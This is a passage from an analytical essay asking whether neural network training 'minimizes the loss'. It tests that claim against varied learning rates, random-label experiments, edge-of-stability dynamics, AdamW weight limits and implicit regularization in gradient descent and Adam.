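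Treating the learning rate as a condition need not exclude every candidate that refers to it. An objective rule already takes the data as an input, and it could also take the learning rate, provided that the same rule covers the whole range. Implicit regularizers could then remain candidates, since their form often depends on the settings. A formula fitted to one learning rate would still fail.

### What if a run goes wrong?

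Some settings prevent training from working at all. In the double well, the curvature at x = 1 is 2, so a run with a learning rate above 2/2 = 1 cannot settle there. With η = 1.2, a run that starts at 1.1 ends up alternating between about 0.731 and 1.140, with an average loss of 0.038, compared with 0.011 at the start. With η = 1.6, a run from 1.5 alternates between 1.5 and −1.5 forever. With any larger learning rate, a run from 1.5 grows without limit.

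If we leave these runs out as "abnormal," and "abnormal" means that the loss did not fall, then the loss passes the test by definition, and any rival could earn a perfect score the same way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ceteris Paribus Laws* (2011) describes the same problem for laws that hold only "other things being equal," like the law that higher demand raises prices. Such a law is false without the qualification, but adding it may make the law untestable.

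Large experiments on trained networks often discard runs that don't reach a low training loss. Jiang and colleagues discarded every network whose loss did not come down to 0.01. They also trained without data augmentation, the common practice of adding altered copies of the images, partly because networks trained with it often couldn't reach that level. *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization* (Dziugaite, Drouin and colleagues, 2020) dropped 300 of its 10,000 runs for failing to fit the training data. The filter made sense for both groups because they wanted to compare networks that had learned their training data about equally well. But it would invalidate a test of whether training minimizes the loss, so anyone who reused their results for that purpose would have to put the discarded runs back.

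One remedy is to fix the range of settings before training. Jiang and colleagues chose three values for each setting, such as learning rates of 0.1, 0.032 and 0.01 for gradient descent with momentum, and batch sizes of 32, 64 and 128. This stops anyone from changing the range after seeing the results. Some circularity remains, because the researchers had tuned the values for each optimizer, and people generally tune by looking for settings that work.

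Using the range that practitioners use has the same weakness. They avoid learning rates that make the loss explode, so the loss falls across that range partly because they chose settings where it does. However, they usually choose among the remaining settings by how well the network does on data it has not trained on, which is not the quantity under test. Their selection also doesn't make a rival quantity more likely to fall unless that quantity tends to fall along with the loss.

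A stability condition is less circular, because we can calculate it from the curvature without checking whether the loss fell, but it is hard to find one of the right strength. Requiring η < 1 in the double well is too weak, because a run from 3 with η = 0.5 goes to −9 on its first step and then diverges. The standard guarantee, η < 2/β, is too strict. For weights between −1.5 and 1.5 the largest curvature is 5.75, so the guarantee only covers learning rates below about 0.35, but a run from 1.5 with a learning rate of 0.7 still lowers the loss at every step. In real networks the sharpness often rises above 2/η during successful training, so a strict stability condition would exclude many of the runs we most want to understand.

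Paul Pietroski and Georges Rey's account of "other things being equal" laws is more flexible. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, someone who asserts such a law promises to name the interfering factor whenever the law fails. For training, this would mean keeping a record of every failed run and excusing a run only if something other than the rising loss explained its failure. The curvature explains why the run with η = 1.2 failed. It also predicts that the weight will overshoot the well on alternate sides, which one can check without measuring the loss.

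### Holding over a range without holding everywhere

Woodward's account gives a reason not to expect a perfect score. He calls a relation invariant if it continues to hold under at least some interventions on the things it relates. In an example he borrows from the economist Trygve Haavelmo, the position of a car's gas pedal determines its top speed on a flat, dry road. The relation no longer holds on a hill, in a headwind, or if the driver stamps on the pedal hard enough to destroy it. Within its range, we can still use it to work out how to change the speed, so it helps to explain the speed.

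We also don't need to know exactly where the range ends. Physicists explained many things with Maxwell's equations of electromagnetism long before they knew that the equations fail at very small scales. They only needed to know that their case lay inside the range. Similarly, "gradient descent lowers the loss" can explain an ordinary run even though it is false of a run with an enormous learning rate.

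Woodward also distinguishes interventions on the things a relation is about from changes in the background. If all the coins in Bill Clinton's pocket happen to be dimes, they would still be dimes if Mars moved or China got a new leader. But a penny put in the pocket won't turn into a dime. Almost any coincidence survives some changes in the background, so surviving them is weak evidence of a real connection.

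This suggests that the variations should not all count equally. The retargeting check and a change of data both intervene on the loss itself, whereas a new seed changes only the background. A thousand more seeds would add little to the case for −‖v‖. Varying the seed and learning rate is still necessary to find out how far a relation extends.

We can sometimes compare two candidates by the ranges over which they hold. In the double well with a learning rate of 0.7, the loss falls at every step from all starting weights between −1.5 and 1.5, except the resting points. The squared distance to the nearest well does so only from those between about −1.26 and 1.26. The second range lies inside the first, so the claim about the loss is more invariant by Woodward's standard.

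Often neither range contains the other. The length of v keeps growing in some runs where the loss explodes, and the loss keeps falling in some runs where weight decay shrinks v. Woodward's answer is that certain changes matter most in each field. Economists want their principles to hold when prices and information change, but don't worry about whether those principles would hold after brain surgery. Lange (2013) similarly ties the laws of an inexact science to what remains stable for that field's purposes. For neural networks, this would favor the settings people actually use, but it also makes the verdict depend on our interests. An engineer who wants to train a network reliably and a theorist who wants to know what a particular learning rate does may reasonably choose different ranges.

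### Average and worst-case scores

The largest studies to measure quantities across varied training looked at generalization, meaning how well a network does on data it has not trained on. Jiang and colleagues tried every combination of three values for each of seven settings, 2,187 in all, and trained more than 10,000 networks, including repetitions. They computed over 40 measures and tested whether a higher value went with a larger gap between a network's errors on new data and on its training data. They scored each measure from −1, if it ranked every pair of networks in the wrong order, to 1, if it ranked every pair correctly.

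Ranking all the networks together can make a measure look better than it is. Jiang and colleagues calculated that a measure based only on the network's depth, and otherwise random, would score 0.362. They therefore also compared networks that differed in one setting at a time and averaged the scores over the seven settings, which reduced this hypothetical measure's score to 0.11. Measures based on sharpness did best overall, but some failed on individual settings. One sharpness measure averaged 0.398, scoring 0.716 when the learning rate varied and 0.816 when the depth varied, but −0.359 for dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training.

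Dziugaite and colleagues objected to averaging because they thought a theory should be judged by its worst case. They tested 24 measures on networks trained with 1,000 combinations of learning rate, depth, width, dataset and amount of data, using ten seeds for each. For every usable pair of combinations that differed in one respect, they recorded how often each measure predicted the wrong direction of change, then looked at the measure's worst pair. Every measure, including those that did well on average, was wrong every time for at least one pair.

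Average and worst-case scores disagree mainly because failures cluster. A measure that is always wrong for one pair in a hundred, and right for the rest, has an average error of 1 percent and a worst-case error of 100 percent. In the study by Dziugaite and colleagues, a measure of flatness did well when the depth went from three blocks of layers to four, but failed completely when it went from four to five. Nearly all of its failures with depth came from one of the two image collections. Noise also matters, because changing the width had so little effect that only 328 of 4,000 comparisons were clear enough to use. Jiang and colleagues had not filtered their comparisons this way. The two studies also used different ranges of settings, so their averages can't be compared directly.

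*Out of Distribution Generalization in Machine Learning* (2021) notes that conditions that are simply harder or noisier than others can dominate a worst-case score. In the robustness test, every reasonable candidate could fail because of a single learning rate that was far too high. Dziugaite and colleagues don't require success under every possible intervention. Their example is a classifier that separates two groups of points with a flat boundary. The size of its weights can help predict its error, but multiplying all the weights by ten after training leaves every classification unchanged. A bound that uses the size of the weights can therefore be useful for ordinary training even though it is no help after this intervention.

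These scores describe how measures rank finished networks, so they don't show whether anything decreases during a run. But one can use the same scoring method to estimate a candidate's pass rate for each combination of settings, averaging over seeds, and then look at the lowest rate as well as the overall average. If a candidate fails in 1 percent of runs at every learning rate, the cause may just be noise. If one learning rate accounts for 1 percent of the runs and the candidate fails in all of those but no others, the average is the same, but the failure is systematic and needs an explanation.

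Later studies have extended the designs. *Generalization Measures under Controlled Covariate Shift* (2026) varies the optimizer, learning rate, batch size, dropout, weight decay and seed, and compares how the same networks rank on clean, corrupted and perturbed images. Cheng and colleagues avoid combining sharpness and complexity into a single score. They look only at pairs of networks in which one is lower on both, and count how often that network generalizes worse. The same idea would help with a candidate objective that mixes the loss and a regularizer in unknown proportions, because a run in which both rise counts against every such mixture with positive weights.

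## Does the stated loss pass?

Replacing the training labels is a demanding variation because it changes what counts as a mistake and leaves everything else alone. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) tried it with standard image classifiers in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*. They gave every training image a random label, so a photograph of a ship might be labeled "frog", and kept those labels for the whole run. They did not adjust the learning rate or any other setting for the new labels. The table gives the share of images that the networks classified correctly, without weight decay or other explicit regularizers.

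| Network and images | Training images, true labels | New images, true labels | Training images, random labels | New images, random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception, CIFAR-10 | 100% | 85.75% | 100% | 9.78% |
| AlexNet, CIFAR-10 | 100% | 76.07% | 99.82% | 9.86% |
| One hidden layer, CIFAR-10 | 100% | 50.51% | 99.34% | 10.61% |
| Inception v3, ImageNet | 99.53% | 59.80% | 95.20% | 0.11% |

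CIFAR-10 has ten classes and ImageNet has a thousand, so the figures in the last column are about what guessing would achieve. With random labels, the loss took longer to start falling, but training as a whole took only a small constant factor longer. The networks even fitted images of pure noise.

These results favor the stated loss as an objective rule. The average error on whatever labels the programmer supplied fell in both kinds of run, while no fixed function, such as the number of mistakes measured against the true labels, can account for both. The results also count against the idea that training minimizes the error on new images. When the labels are random, no setting of the weights can beat guessing on new images, yet training kept changing the weights until they fitted tens of thousands of arbitrary labels. Even with true labels, accuracy on new images in the ImageNet run without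 regularizers reached 63.16 percent and then fell to 59.80 percent by the end.

One combination, AlexNet with weight decay, did not converge on random labels, so it counts as a failure. However, Inception v3 still fitted 91 percent of the random ImageNet labels with both weight decay and dropout.

Later work has mostly refined what the experiment shows about generalization. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) explains that if these networks could represent only simple patterns, random labels would have produced a high training error. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) adds that the result shows only that an explanation based on the architecture alone is usually too weak, not that deep networks can't generalize. Networks can also learn something useful from random labels. In *What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?* (2020), training on them sometimes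 helped a network learn a second task, but sometimes hurt because the later layers had become too specialized.

### Repeating the run with other seeds and networks

*PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) compares fifty pretraining runs of language models, with ten seeds at each of five sizes from 14 million to 410 million weights. The seed determined the starting weights and which data went into each batch. Each run lasted 143,000 steps, and the loss spiked in two of them, both at the largest size. If we count each spike as a failure, the loss passes in 96 percent of all runs but in 80 percent of those at 410 million weights. Both of the failed runs might pass if the loss were averaged over a long enough window.

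Pietroski and Rey's rule for excusing a failure requires a cause that we can identify without looking at the loss, and there is a possible one here. Van der Wal and colleagues tracked statistics of the weights and found that the two runs left the usual sequence of training phases long before their accuracy suffered. The departure coincided with an increase in the spread of the weight matrices' singular values, which measure how strongly a matrix stretches its inputs in different directions. This is the right kind of evidence, though it doesn't prove that the spread caused the spikes.

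In the same runs, accuracy on multiple-choice questions fell between about step 10,000 and step 100,000 at every model size except the largest, so training does not minimize mistakes on benchmark questions. Models that differed only in their seed also gave different answers, with an agreement score of about 0.5 by the end of training, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

Mao, Griniasty and colleagues (2023), in *The Training Process of Many Deep Networks Explores the Same Low-Dimensional Manifold*, varied much more than the seed. They trained 2,296 configurations on CIFAR-10, with different architectures, sizes, optimizers, learning rates, batch sizes, weight decay and starting weights. Because weights can't be compared across architectures, they described each network by the probabilities it gave to every class for every training image, which takes 450,000 numbers. Three dimensions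 captured 76 percent of the structure in the distances among 151,407 checkpoints. Architecture made the most difference to a run's path, while learning rate and batch size made little. Networks that had first learned random labels soon joined the same path when trained on the true ones, so the pattern holds even for starting points far outside the usual range.

Mao and colleagues measure the distance between two sets of predictions so that the distance to the correct answers is exactly half the loss. In this space, getting closer to the solution is therefore the same as lowering the loss, and no longer a rival to it. The two differed in the double well, and they would differ here too under another choice of distance.

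The loss did not fall smoothly in every run. In 370 runs, some checkpoints were off the common path and got 90 percent of the training images wrong. Mao and colleagues count a network as off the path if its distance to the correct answers exceeds 2, which means a loss above 4. A new network gives all ten classes roughly equal probability, which means a loss of about 2.3, so the loss in these runs had climbed well above its starting value, though more than half of the networks later reached zero error. Early in training, the off-path networks came from gradient descent with batches of more than 500 images, and later they came mainly from Adam. Mao and colleagues had also removed runs that ended in numerical overflow. A test of the loss would have to include those runs.

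There is another reason not to count the 2,296 runs as independent confirmations. *An Analytical Characterization of Sloppiness in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that the shared path comes from the task, not the networks. If so, any quantity that decreases along this path will pass in nearly every run on the same data, even if it is unrelated to the objective. Mao and colleagues' measure of progress, a network's position along the shortest route from uniform guessing to the correct answers, tracks the training error closely across all the architectures. A candidate built from this measure would do almost as well as the loss, so changing the labels separates candidates better than changing the random seed.

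### Why the loss goes up and comes back down

The main evidence against the stated loss is that once the sharpness reaches about 2/η, where η is the learning rate, the loss often rises for short stretches even when every training step uses the full dataset. Cohen and colleagues describe a vision transformer, trained with a learning rate of 0.01, whose sharpness reached the limit of 200 around step 2,900 and then hovered near it. Researchers call this regime the edge of stability.

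Nobody has yet explained why the sharpness climbs, but it does so in large networks as well as small ones. *A Scalable Measure of Loss Landscape Curvature for Analyzing the Training Dynamics* (2026) found the climb in language models with 7 billion weights, and *Does LLM Pre-Training Typically Occur at the Edge of Stability?* (2026) reports that the edge of stability is widespread in language-model pretraining.

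We can see why the loss comes back down from a loss with two weights, simplified from an example in *The Multiple Timescales of Gradient Descent on the Edge of Stability*:

L(x, y) = ½yx² − 0.01y

The landscape is a valley that runs along the line x = 0. Its floor slopes gently downward as y increases, and the curvature across it is y, so the valley gets narrower on the way down. With a learning rate of 0.5, the limit on the curvature is 2/0.5 = 4, and each step of gradient descent gives

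x(next) = (1 − 0.5y)x

y(next) = y + 0.005 − 0.25x²

While x is close to zero, y rises by about 0.005 per step. Once y passes 4, x changes sign at every step and grows in magnitude. But x² is positive on both sides of the valley, so every large swing pushes y down. From x = 0.3 and y = 4.2, the next two values of x are −0.33 and 0.36, while y falls to 4.18 and then 4.16. The loss rises from 0.147 to 0.186 to 0.228 over those steps. Eventually y drops below 4, the swings shrink, and y starts to rise again.

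The walls are less steep where the valley is wider, so from partway up either wall, moving toward the wider part is one way to go down.

The same thing happens in a network with many weights. Let w̄ be the average position of the weights, u the direction in which the loss curves most, x the current displacement along u, and S the sharpness. The gradient at the displaced position is approximately

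∇L(w̄ + xu) ≈ ∇L(w̄) + xSu + ½x²∇S

The middle term makes the weights bounce, but it cancels over time because x is positive about as often as it is negative. The last term does not cancel, so on average gradient descent lowers the sharpness as well as the loss, and it lowers the sharpness more strongly when the swings are larger.

### How the loss behaves along the averaged path

The central flow, which Cohen and colleagues use to describe the averaged weights, replaces x² with its average σ²:

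dw/dt = −η(∇L + ½σ²∇S)

It then needs a value for σ². If the gradient would lower the sharpness anyway, σ² is zero and the central flow is the same as gradient flow. If the gradient would push the sharpness above 2/η, Cohen and colleagues choose the one value that holds it at the limit. When only one direction has reached the limit, this is

σ² = 2(−∇L · ∇S)/‖∇S‖²

In the two-weight example, σ² is 0.02, which corresponds to swings of about 0.14.

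With σ² chosen this way, the sharpness term exactly cancels the part of the downhill direction that would raise the sharpness. Only the rest of the gradient, P∇L, moves the weights, so the loss never rises along this path. In the two-weight example, P∇L is zero once y reaches 4, and the loss on the valley floor stops falling. It would fall forever if y could keep growing, but the learning rate prevents that.

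This proof is about an idealized path, so it applies to real training only as far as real runs follow that path. It assumes that the bouncing is fast compared with everything else and that the approximation above is accurate, and it takes the cap on the sharpness from observation. *The Multiple Timescales of Gradient Descent on the Edge of Stability* obtains the same flow as the limit for very steep valleys, but it has to assume the cap too, and its author regards the results as well-supported conjectures, not theorems. The cap fails if the two-weight example starts at exactly x = 0, because then nothing bounces and y climbs past 4 without end. That paper adds a small term to its own example to keep x from staying at 0.

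Cohen and colleagues tested the central flow on six architectures, including a convolutional network, a vision transformer and a Mamba sequence model. They used small tasks, a subset of CIFAR-10 and a synthetic sorting problem, because computing the flow takes a lot of compute. The real weights generally stayed close to the central flow, and much closer to it than to gradient flow. *Edge Flow* (2026) independently found a good match on a convolutional network, though the real sharpness settled somewhat above 2/η once several directions had reached the limit.

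The central flow matched real runs less closely at high learning rates, after large spikes, with cross-entropy loss (the usual loss for classifiers) and with non-smooth components such as ReLU, which sets negative signals to zero. At very high learning rates, real runs sometimes diverged partway through training, which the central flow never does. The stated loss fails the test in those runs, even if it falls along the central flow.

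In milder cases, the result can depend on how we average. The double-well run with η = 1.2 ended up alternating between two points, and its average loss was higher than at the start. The formulas in *The Map Behind the Flow* (2026) put the midpoint of this cycle at ½√(1 + 3/η), or about 0.935. The loss at the midpoint is 0.004, compared with 0.011 at the start. So the run fails if we average the recorded losses but passes if we average the weights first. The midpoint is also close to 0.943, which is as near as the weight can get to the well without the curvature exceeding 2/1.2.

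The loss at the averaged weights reflects progress that a programmer can obtain, even though the network is never actually at that midpoint. Cohen and colleagues note that this loss resembles what one would get by lowering the learning rate at the end of training, which people often do. In the double well, cutting the rate to 0.5 would bring the weight to rest at 1.

### Minibatches and adaptive optimizers

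The proof that the loss falls covers full-batch gradient descent, and most training uses minibatches. *Edge of Stochastic Stability* (2024) found that in minibatch training, the quantity that settles at 2/η is not the sharpness of the full loss but the "Batch Sharpness", B, which is the curvature of each minibatch's loss along its own gradient, averaged over minibatches. If g is the gradient on a minibatch, one step changes the loss on that minibatch by about

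−η‖g‖²(1 − ηB/2)

on average. When B reaches 2/η, this is zero. At the edge, in other words, a typical step makes no progress even on the examples from which the program computed it. A step-by-step test of the minibatch loss would find almost nothing, and any decline in the full loss has to show up over longer stretches.

In minibatch training, the sharpness of the full loss stays below 2/η. *SGD at the Edge of Stability* (2026) attributes the gap to minibatch noise and derives a formula in which doubling the batch size halves the gap. Cohen and colleagues leave open whether a central flow exists for minibatch training, because the noise may prevent the weights from oscillating around any fixed path.

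The argument for gradient descent does not carry over to Scalar RMSProp, an adaptive optimizer that divides the learning rate by a running measure of the gradient's size. In the central flow that Cohen and colleagues derived for it, the strength of the push toward lower sharpness depends partly on the optimizer's settings, so the push need not exactly hold the sharpness steady. They note that no steadily falling quantity follows directly from this flow. Regis and Chewi (2026), in *Unifying Central Flow, Rod Flow, and the Edge Coupling*, have since derived central flows for momentum, Adam and AdamW (a version of Adam with a different form of weight decay). These flows track the real weights well, but that does not by itself show that the loss falls along them.

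Regis and Chewi also work with a possible successor to the loss. The edge coupling is a function of two consecutive sets of weights:

A(w, w′) = L(w) + L(w′) − ‖w − w′‖²/(2η)

The gradient of the edge coupling is zero exactly where gradient descent either stops or alternates between two points. For example, in the double well with η = 1.6, it is zero for the alternation between 1.5 and −1.5, because the slope at 1.5 and the gap between the points divided by η are both 1.875. But training does not minimize the edge coupling. Regis and Chewi show that the midpoint of the two sets of weights moves downhill on it while the separation between them moves uphill. So although the edge coupling describes the alternation better than the loss does, it is a worse candidate for the objective.

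### Does "the loss, within a limit" count?

The learning rate limits sharpness only as a side effect, but programmers use weight decay deliberately to limit the size of the weights. In AdamW, that limit is strict. Adam with an ordinary weight penalty adds ½λ‖w‖² to the loss, where λ sets the penalty's strength. AdamW instead leaves the loss unchanged and multiplies every weight by 1 − ηλ at each step, where η is the learning rate. *Implicit Bias of AdamW* (Xie and Li, 2024) studies how this shrinkage affects where training ends up.

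There is a proof that if full-batch AdamW converges, it converges to a Karush-Kuhn-Tucker (KKT) point of the loss, subject to no weight being larger than 1/λ in absolute value, where λ is the weight decay coefficient. The KKT conditions extend "the slope is zero" to problems with limits. Here, they mean that any weight whose slope is not zero sits at the limit, and that the loss would fall only if the weight moved past it. If every weight ends up inside the limit, the condition is the ordinary one that all the slopes are zero.

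Take the double well with λ = 2, so the limit is 0.5. Adding the penalty to the loss would give L + x², whose only resting point is zero. Under AdamW, by contrast, the weight can come to rest at 0.5 or −0.5, where the slope of L still points toward the well. Xie and Li treat AdamW as a smoothed version of a simpler rule, which moves each weight at a constant speed against the sign of its slope and also applies the decay. With very small steps, this rule gives

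dx/dt = −sign(L′(x)) − 2x

When the weight starts at 0.1, it rises to 0.5 and the loss falls from 0.245 to 0.141. When it starts at 0.9, it falls to 0.5, away from the minimum at 1, and the loss rises from 0.009 to 0.141. When it starts at 1.5, the loss falls to zero as the weight passes through 1, then rises to 0.141. The stated loss fails the test in the last two runs, and neither noise nor overly large steps can explain the failures.

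Both failures involve runs that start outside the limit. For any number of weights, the same rule changes the loss at the rate

dL/dt = −‖∇L‖₁ − λ(w · ∇L)

where ‖∇L‖₁ is the sum of the absolute slopes. As long as no weight is larger than 1/λ, the second term can never outweigh the first, so the loss never rises. Outside the limit it can. Xie and Li also show that a run that starts outside moves toward the limit exponentially fast, measured in accumulated learning rate, and that a run inside never leaves.

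Their theorem about AdamW itself is more limited, since it covers only the endpoint. It also requires learning rates that never increase and that add up to infinity, and a momentum setting no larger than the one that controls the average of squared gradients. They give a counterexample in which AdamW converges elsewhere when the last condition fails. The theorem does not guarantee that the weights converge, and the ImageNet runs with a persistently large gradient norm give us reason to doubt that they do. Even for a run that does converge, inferring the objective from where the process can stop would repeat Harris's mistake, because the hilltop at x = 0 is also a KKT point.

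"The loss, within a limit set by the settings" can count as a pass, because the test allows an objective rule to take the settings as inputs. But one could excuse any failure by inventing a limit afterward. The limits 2/η and 1/λ are less suspicious because they follow from the settings before the run begins, and changing the settings should move them. In their first study of the edge of stability, Cohen and colleagues cut the learning rate partway through a run. The sharpness began to rise at once and stopped only when it reached the new, higher limit.

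That experiment is also evidence against treating low sharpness as a goal in its own right. The sharpness rises freely until it reaches the limit, whereas training that minimized a fixed mixture of loss and sharpness would trade one against the other throughout.

One drawback is that the rule gets longer as the set of variations gets wider. *Momentum Further Constrains Sharpness at the Edge of Stochastic Stability* (2026) points out that momentum raises the limit on sharpness in full-batch training by a factor that depends on the momentum setting. With minibatches, the limit applies to a different quantity instead of sharpness. A rule that needs a new clause for each optimizer is closer to a list of separate findings than to one objective.

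The rule also has to cover runs that start outside the limit. For the simplified AdamW rule in the double well, we could add a penalty for exceeding it:

L(x) + c · max(0, |x| − 0.5)

This falls during every run that moves at all, for any c above about 0.385, the steepest slope between 0.5 and 1. The runs show that getting within the limit takes priority over lowering the loss, but not how to weigh a small violation against a large loss.

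A similar priority appears with sharpness. *Rod Flow* (2026) examines the loss √(1 + x²y²), which has its lowest value, 1, everywhere along both axes. At a point on the x-axis, the curvature is x². Suppose η = 0.5, so the limit is 4, and a run starts at x = 3 and y = 0.01. This is almost at a minimum, but the curvature there is about 9. The first step multiplies the loss's excess over 1 by about twelve, and in runs of this kind the weights keep bouncing until the curvature falls to the limit. The new minimum has the same loss as the one near the starting point, so the loss alone doesn't explain the move.

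## Does the regularizer created by finite steps pass?

Finite steps also change where a run goes even when the sharpness is far below 2/η and the weights don't bounce. At each step, the program computes the slope once and then moves the weights in a straight line, even though the slope changes along the way. Barrett and Dherin (2020) showed in *Implicit Gradient Regularization* that these straight steps follow nearly the same path that gradient flow would take if it descended the stated loss plus a penalty on steep slopes.

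### Where the extra term comes from

One step of gradient descent takes the weights from w to w − η∇L. If gradient flow starts at the same w and runs for a time η, it ends at

w − η∇L + (η²/2)H∇L

plus terms of order η³. The last term is there because the gradient changes during the motion, at a rate that depends on the Hessian H. The straight step leaves it out. For a smooth path to end where the step does, we have to add −(η/2)H∇L to its velocity. Since H∇L is half the gradient of ‖∇L‖², the corrected velocity is

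dw/dt = −∇(L + (η/4)‖∇L‖²)

The function in parentheses is a modified loss. It adds correction terms to the stated loss so that smooth descent on the sum tracks the real training run more closely.

In the double well, a gradient descent step from 1.5 with η = 0.1 reaches 1.3125. In the same time, gradient flow on L reaches 1.3544 and gradient flow on the modified loss reaches 1.3280. With η = 0.01, the flow on L differs from the discrete step by about 0.0005, and the flow on the modified loss differs by about 0.00002. In general, the error after one step shrinks in proportion to η² for L and η³ for the modified loss.

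The correction doesn't change the endpoint of that run, which is 1 either way. It matters more when a loss has many equally good minima. Consider the loss ½(3/2 − 2ab)² with two weights, a and b, a version of an example that Barrett and Dherin use. It is zero along the curve ab = 3/4. Gradient flow never changes b² − a², so a run that starts at a = 2.8 and b = 3.5 ends where a² + b² is about 4.66. Each step of gradient descent multiplies b² − a² by 1 − 8η²L, and with η = 0.01 a run from the same start ends where a² + b² is about 4.00. The curvature there is about 16, compared with 18.6 at the gradient flow endpoint. Smooth descent on the modified loss shrinks b² − a² at the same rate as gradient descent, to leading order.

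L is zero at both endpoints, so we can't use it to predict which one a run will reach, but we can use the modified loss. Barrett and Dherin also show that every local minimum of L is a local minimum of the modified loss. The correction therefore affects only the route a run takes and which of the connected solutions it reaches, and doesn't help it escape from a bad valley.

### Can falling distinguish the two losses?

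With the settings fixed, the modified loss describes a run better than L does. But the robustness test only checks whether a quantity falls, and both do. The modified loss is L + ε‖∇L‖², the rival that survived the retargeting check, with ε = η/4. As long as the curvature never drops below −2/η, the modified loss falls along gradient flow on L, and L falls along gradient flow on the modified loss. Preferring the modified loss therefore requires a stricter criterion than the test uses, namely how closely descent on it follows the run.

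The penalty ‖∇L‖² alone fails the test, as Harris's candidate did, because the slope can rise during a run. Barrett and Dherin predict that larger learning rates keep the slope smaller relative to the loss, but they don't claim that it falls throughout a run. They tested their prediction by comparing runs of five-layer networks trained on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, with learning rates from 0.0005 to 0.5 and widths from 50 to 1,600 units per layer. They compared the networks at the moment of highest accuracy on new images, because gradients shrink anyway as a run converges. The average squared slope at that moment was smaller in networks trained with larger learning rates.

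Varying η also changes the weight of the penalty, so the fixed combination L + 0.025‖∇L‖² is correct only for η = 0.1. As η goes to zero the penalty vanishes, and the modified losses for different learning rates have only L in common. This favors L as what training minimizes, unless each learning rate counts as a separate training process.

The formula L + (η/4)‖∇L‖² can still pass as an objective rule that takes η as an input, at least for plain gradient descent with small enough steps. For larger steps, the modified loss needs further terms in η², η³ and so on, and the series no longer converges near instability.

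Rosca and Deisenroth (2023), in *Implicit regularisation in stochastic gradient descent*, point out that the modified loss isn't unique either. Matching a single step determines the correction only at the point where the step began, and several flows match it equally well. The usual formula comes from also requiring the same flow to work at every step.

### The penalty under minibatches

Smith, Dherin and colleagues (2021), in *On the Origin of Implicit Regularization in Stochastic Gradient Descent*, extended the derivation to minibatches. Suppose an epoch, or one pass through the data, consists of m minibatches with losses L₁ to Lₘ. The program computes each minibatch's gradient after the earlier ones have already moved the weights, so the result depends on their order. Smith and colleagues averaged over all possible orders. Every order has a reverse, in which each pair of minibatches comes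 the other way round, and this makes the average simple. After one epoch, the mean position of the weights lies close to gradient flow on

L + (η/4m) Σ‖∇Lₖ‖²

This penalizes the full gradient, as before, and also differences between the minibatch gradients. If two minibatches have gradients 1 and −1, the slope of L is zero but the penalty is η/4. A minimum of L may therefore not be a minimum of this modified loss. It is one if the network can fit every training example at once, because every minibatch gradient is then zero there. When the batch size B is small compared with the dataset, the part of the penalty that comes from differences between minibatches is proportional to η/B.

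The formula describes the average of many runs with different seeds, so an individual run can depart from it. The random part cancels if a run goes through the minibatches once and then again in reverse order, but people don't usually train that way. Smith and colleagues also assume that ηm is small, which they call an extreme approximation. In their main experiment, with the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images in batches of 32, ηm is about 24 at the best learning rate.

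Rosca and Deisenroth derived a version for the exact order of the minibatches, with no averaging. It contains a term that favors agreement between the current minibatch's gradient and those of the minibatches before it. This modified loss depends on the batch order and on the weights at the start of the stretch, so it can't be a candidate in the robustness test. The averaged formula can be a candidate, but it describes any particular run less accurately.

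### Adam can reverse the sign

Momentum strengthens the penalty. If β is the share of the previous step that carries over into the next, the penalty is (1 + β)/(1 − β) times as strong as in plain gradient descent with the same overall step size. For the common choice β = 0.9, that factor is 19.

Adam is a harder case for anyone who thinks that training keeps gradients small. It moves each weight by a running average of its gradients, divided by the square root of a running average of its squared gradients. The settings β and ρ (often written β₁ and β₂) determine how slowly these two averages forget, and a small constant ε prevents division by zero. Cattaneo, Klusowski and Shigida (2024), in *On the Implicit Bias of Adam*, derived the correction for full-batch training. When the slopes are large compared with √ε, the modified loss is approximately

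L + (η/2)[(1 + β)/(1 − β) − (1 + ρ)/(1 − ρ)]‖∇L‖₁

where ‖∇L‖₁ is again the sum of the absolute slopes. The bracket can have either sign.

| β | ρ | Bracket | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.999 | 19 − 1999 = −1980 | favors large gradients |
| 0.9 | 0.95 | 19 − 39 = −20 | favors large gradients |
| 0.95 | 0.95 | 39 − 39 = 0 | none |
| 0.95 | 0.9 | 39 − 19 = +20 | penalizes large gradients |

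The first row is the default in widely used software, and the second is common in training large language models.

The sign depends on which average has the longer memory. Suppose a weight's slope has been shrinking. Both averages still contain the older, larger slopes. In the numerator, these lengthen the step and speed up the move toward smaller slopes, while in the denominator they shorten the step and slow that move. With the default settings, the average age of the slopes is 9 steps in the numerator and 999 in the denominator, so the denominator has a much larger effect. At a learning rate of 0.001, the formula subtracts a sizable term, about 0.99‖∇L‖₁, from the loss.

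Whether training favors small or large gradients depends on two settings, β and ρ, that many users never change. The effect of the learning rate also depends on them. In the two-weight example with minima along ab = 3/4, Cattaneo and colleagues found that raising the learning rate moves Adam toward smaller gradients when β is well above ρ, and toward larger ones when ρ is above β.

The correction can also change sign within a run. Once a weight's slope is far below √ε, the memory in the denominator stops mattering and Adam behaves like gradient descent with momentum, which penalizes large gradients. Under the default settings, the full formula gives a sign change at a slope of about a tenth of √ε. If some weights have passed this point and others have not, their corrections together may not be the gradient of any single function, so there may be no modified loss to test.

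Cattaneo and colleagues trained ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, on CIFAR-10 with full-batch Adam. With β fixed at 0.99, raising ρ made the gradient larger and lowered accuracy on new images. With ρ fixed at 0.999, raising β did the opposite. They averaged the first comparison over five seeds and the second over three, and saw similar patterns in a smaller convolutional network and a vision transformer. They kept β and ρ fairly close together because the loss spikes sharply when ρ is much larger than β, and no smooth path could follow such a run closely.

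These trends agree with the formula, but they come from comparing different runs. Within a run, the size of the gradient typically fell, rose again and then fell until it leveled off. The gradient's size would therefore fail the every-step reading of the test, whatever the sign of the correction.

Minibatches can reverse the effect again. Cattaneo and Shigida (2026), in *The Effect of Mini-Batch Noise on the Implicit Bias of Adam*, compare the batch size with a noise scale, which is the total variance of per-example gradients divided by the squared length of the full gradient. With β = 0.9 and batches much larger than twice this noise scale, raising ρ strengthens the pull toward large gradients, as in full-batch training. With batches much smaller than twice the noise scale, raising ρ has the opposite overall effect, because minibatch noise adds a penalty that grows faster with ρ than the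 pull does.

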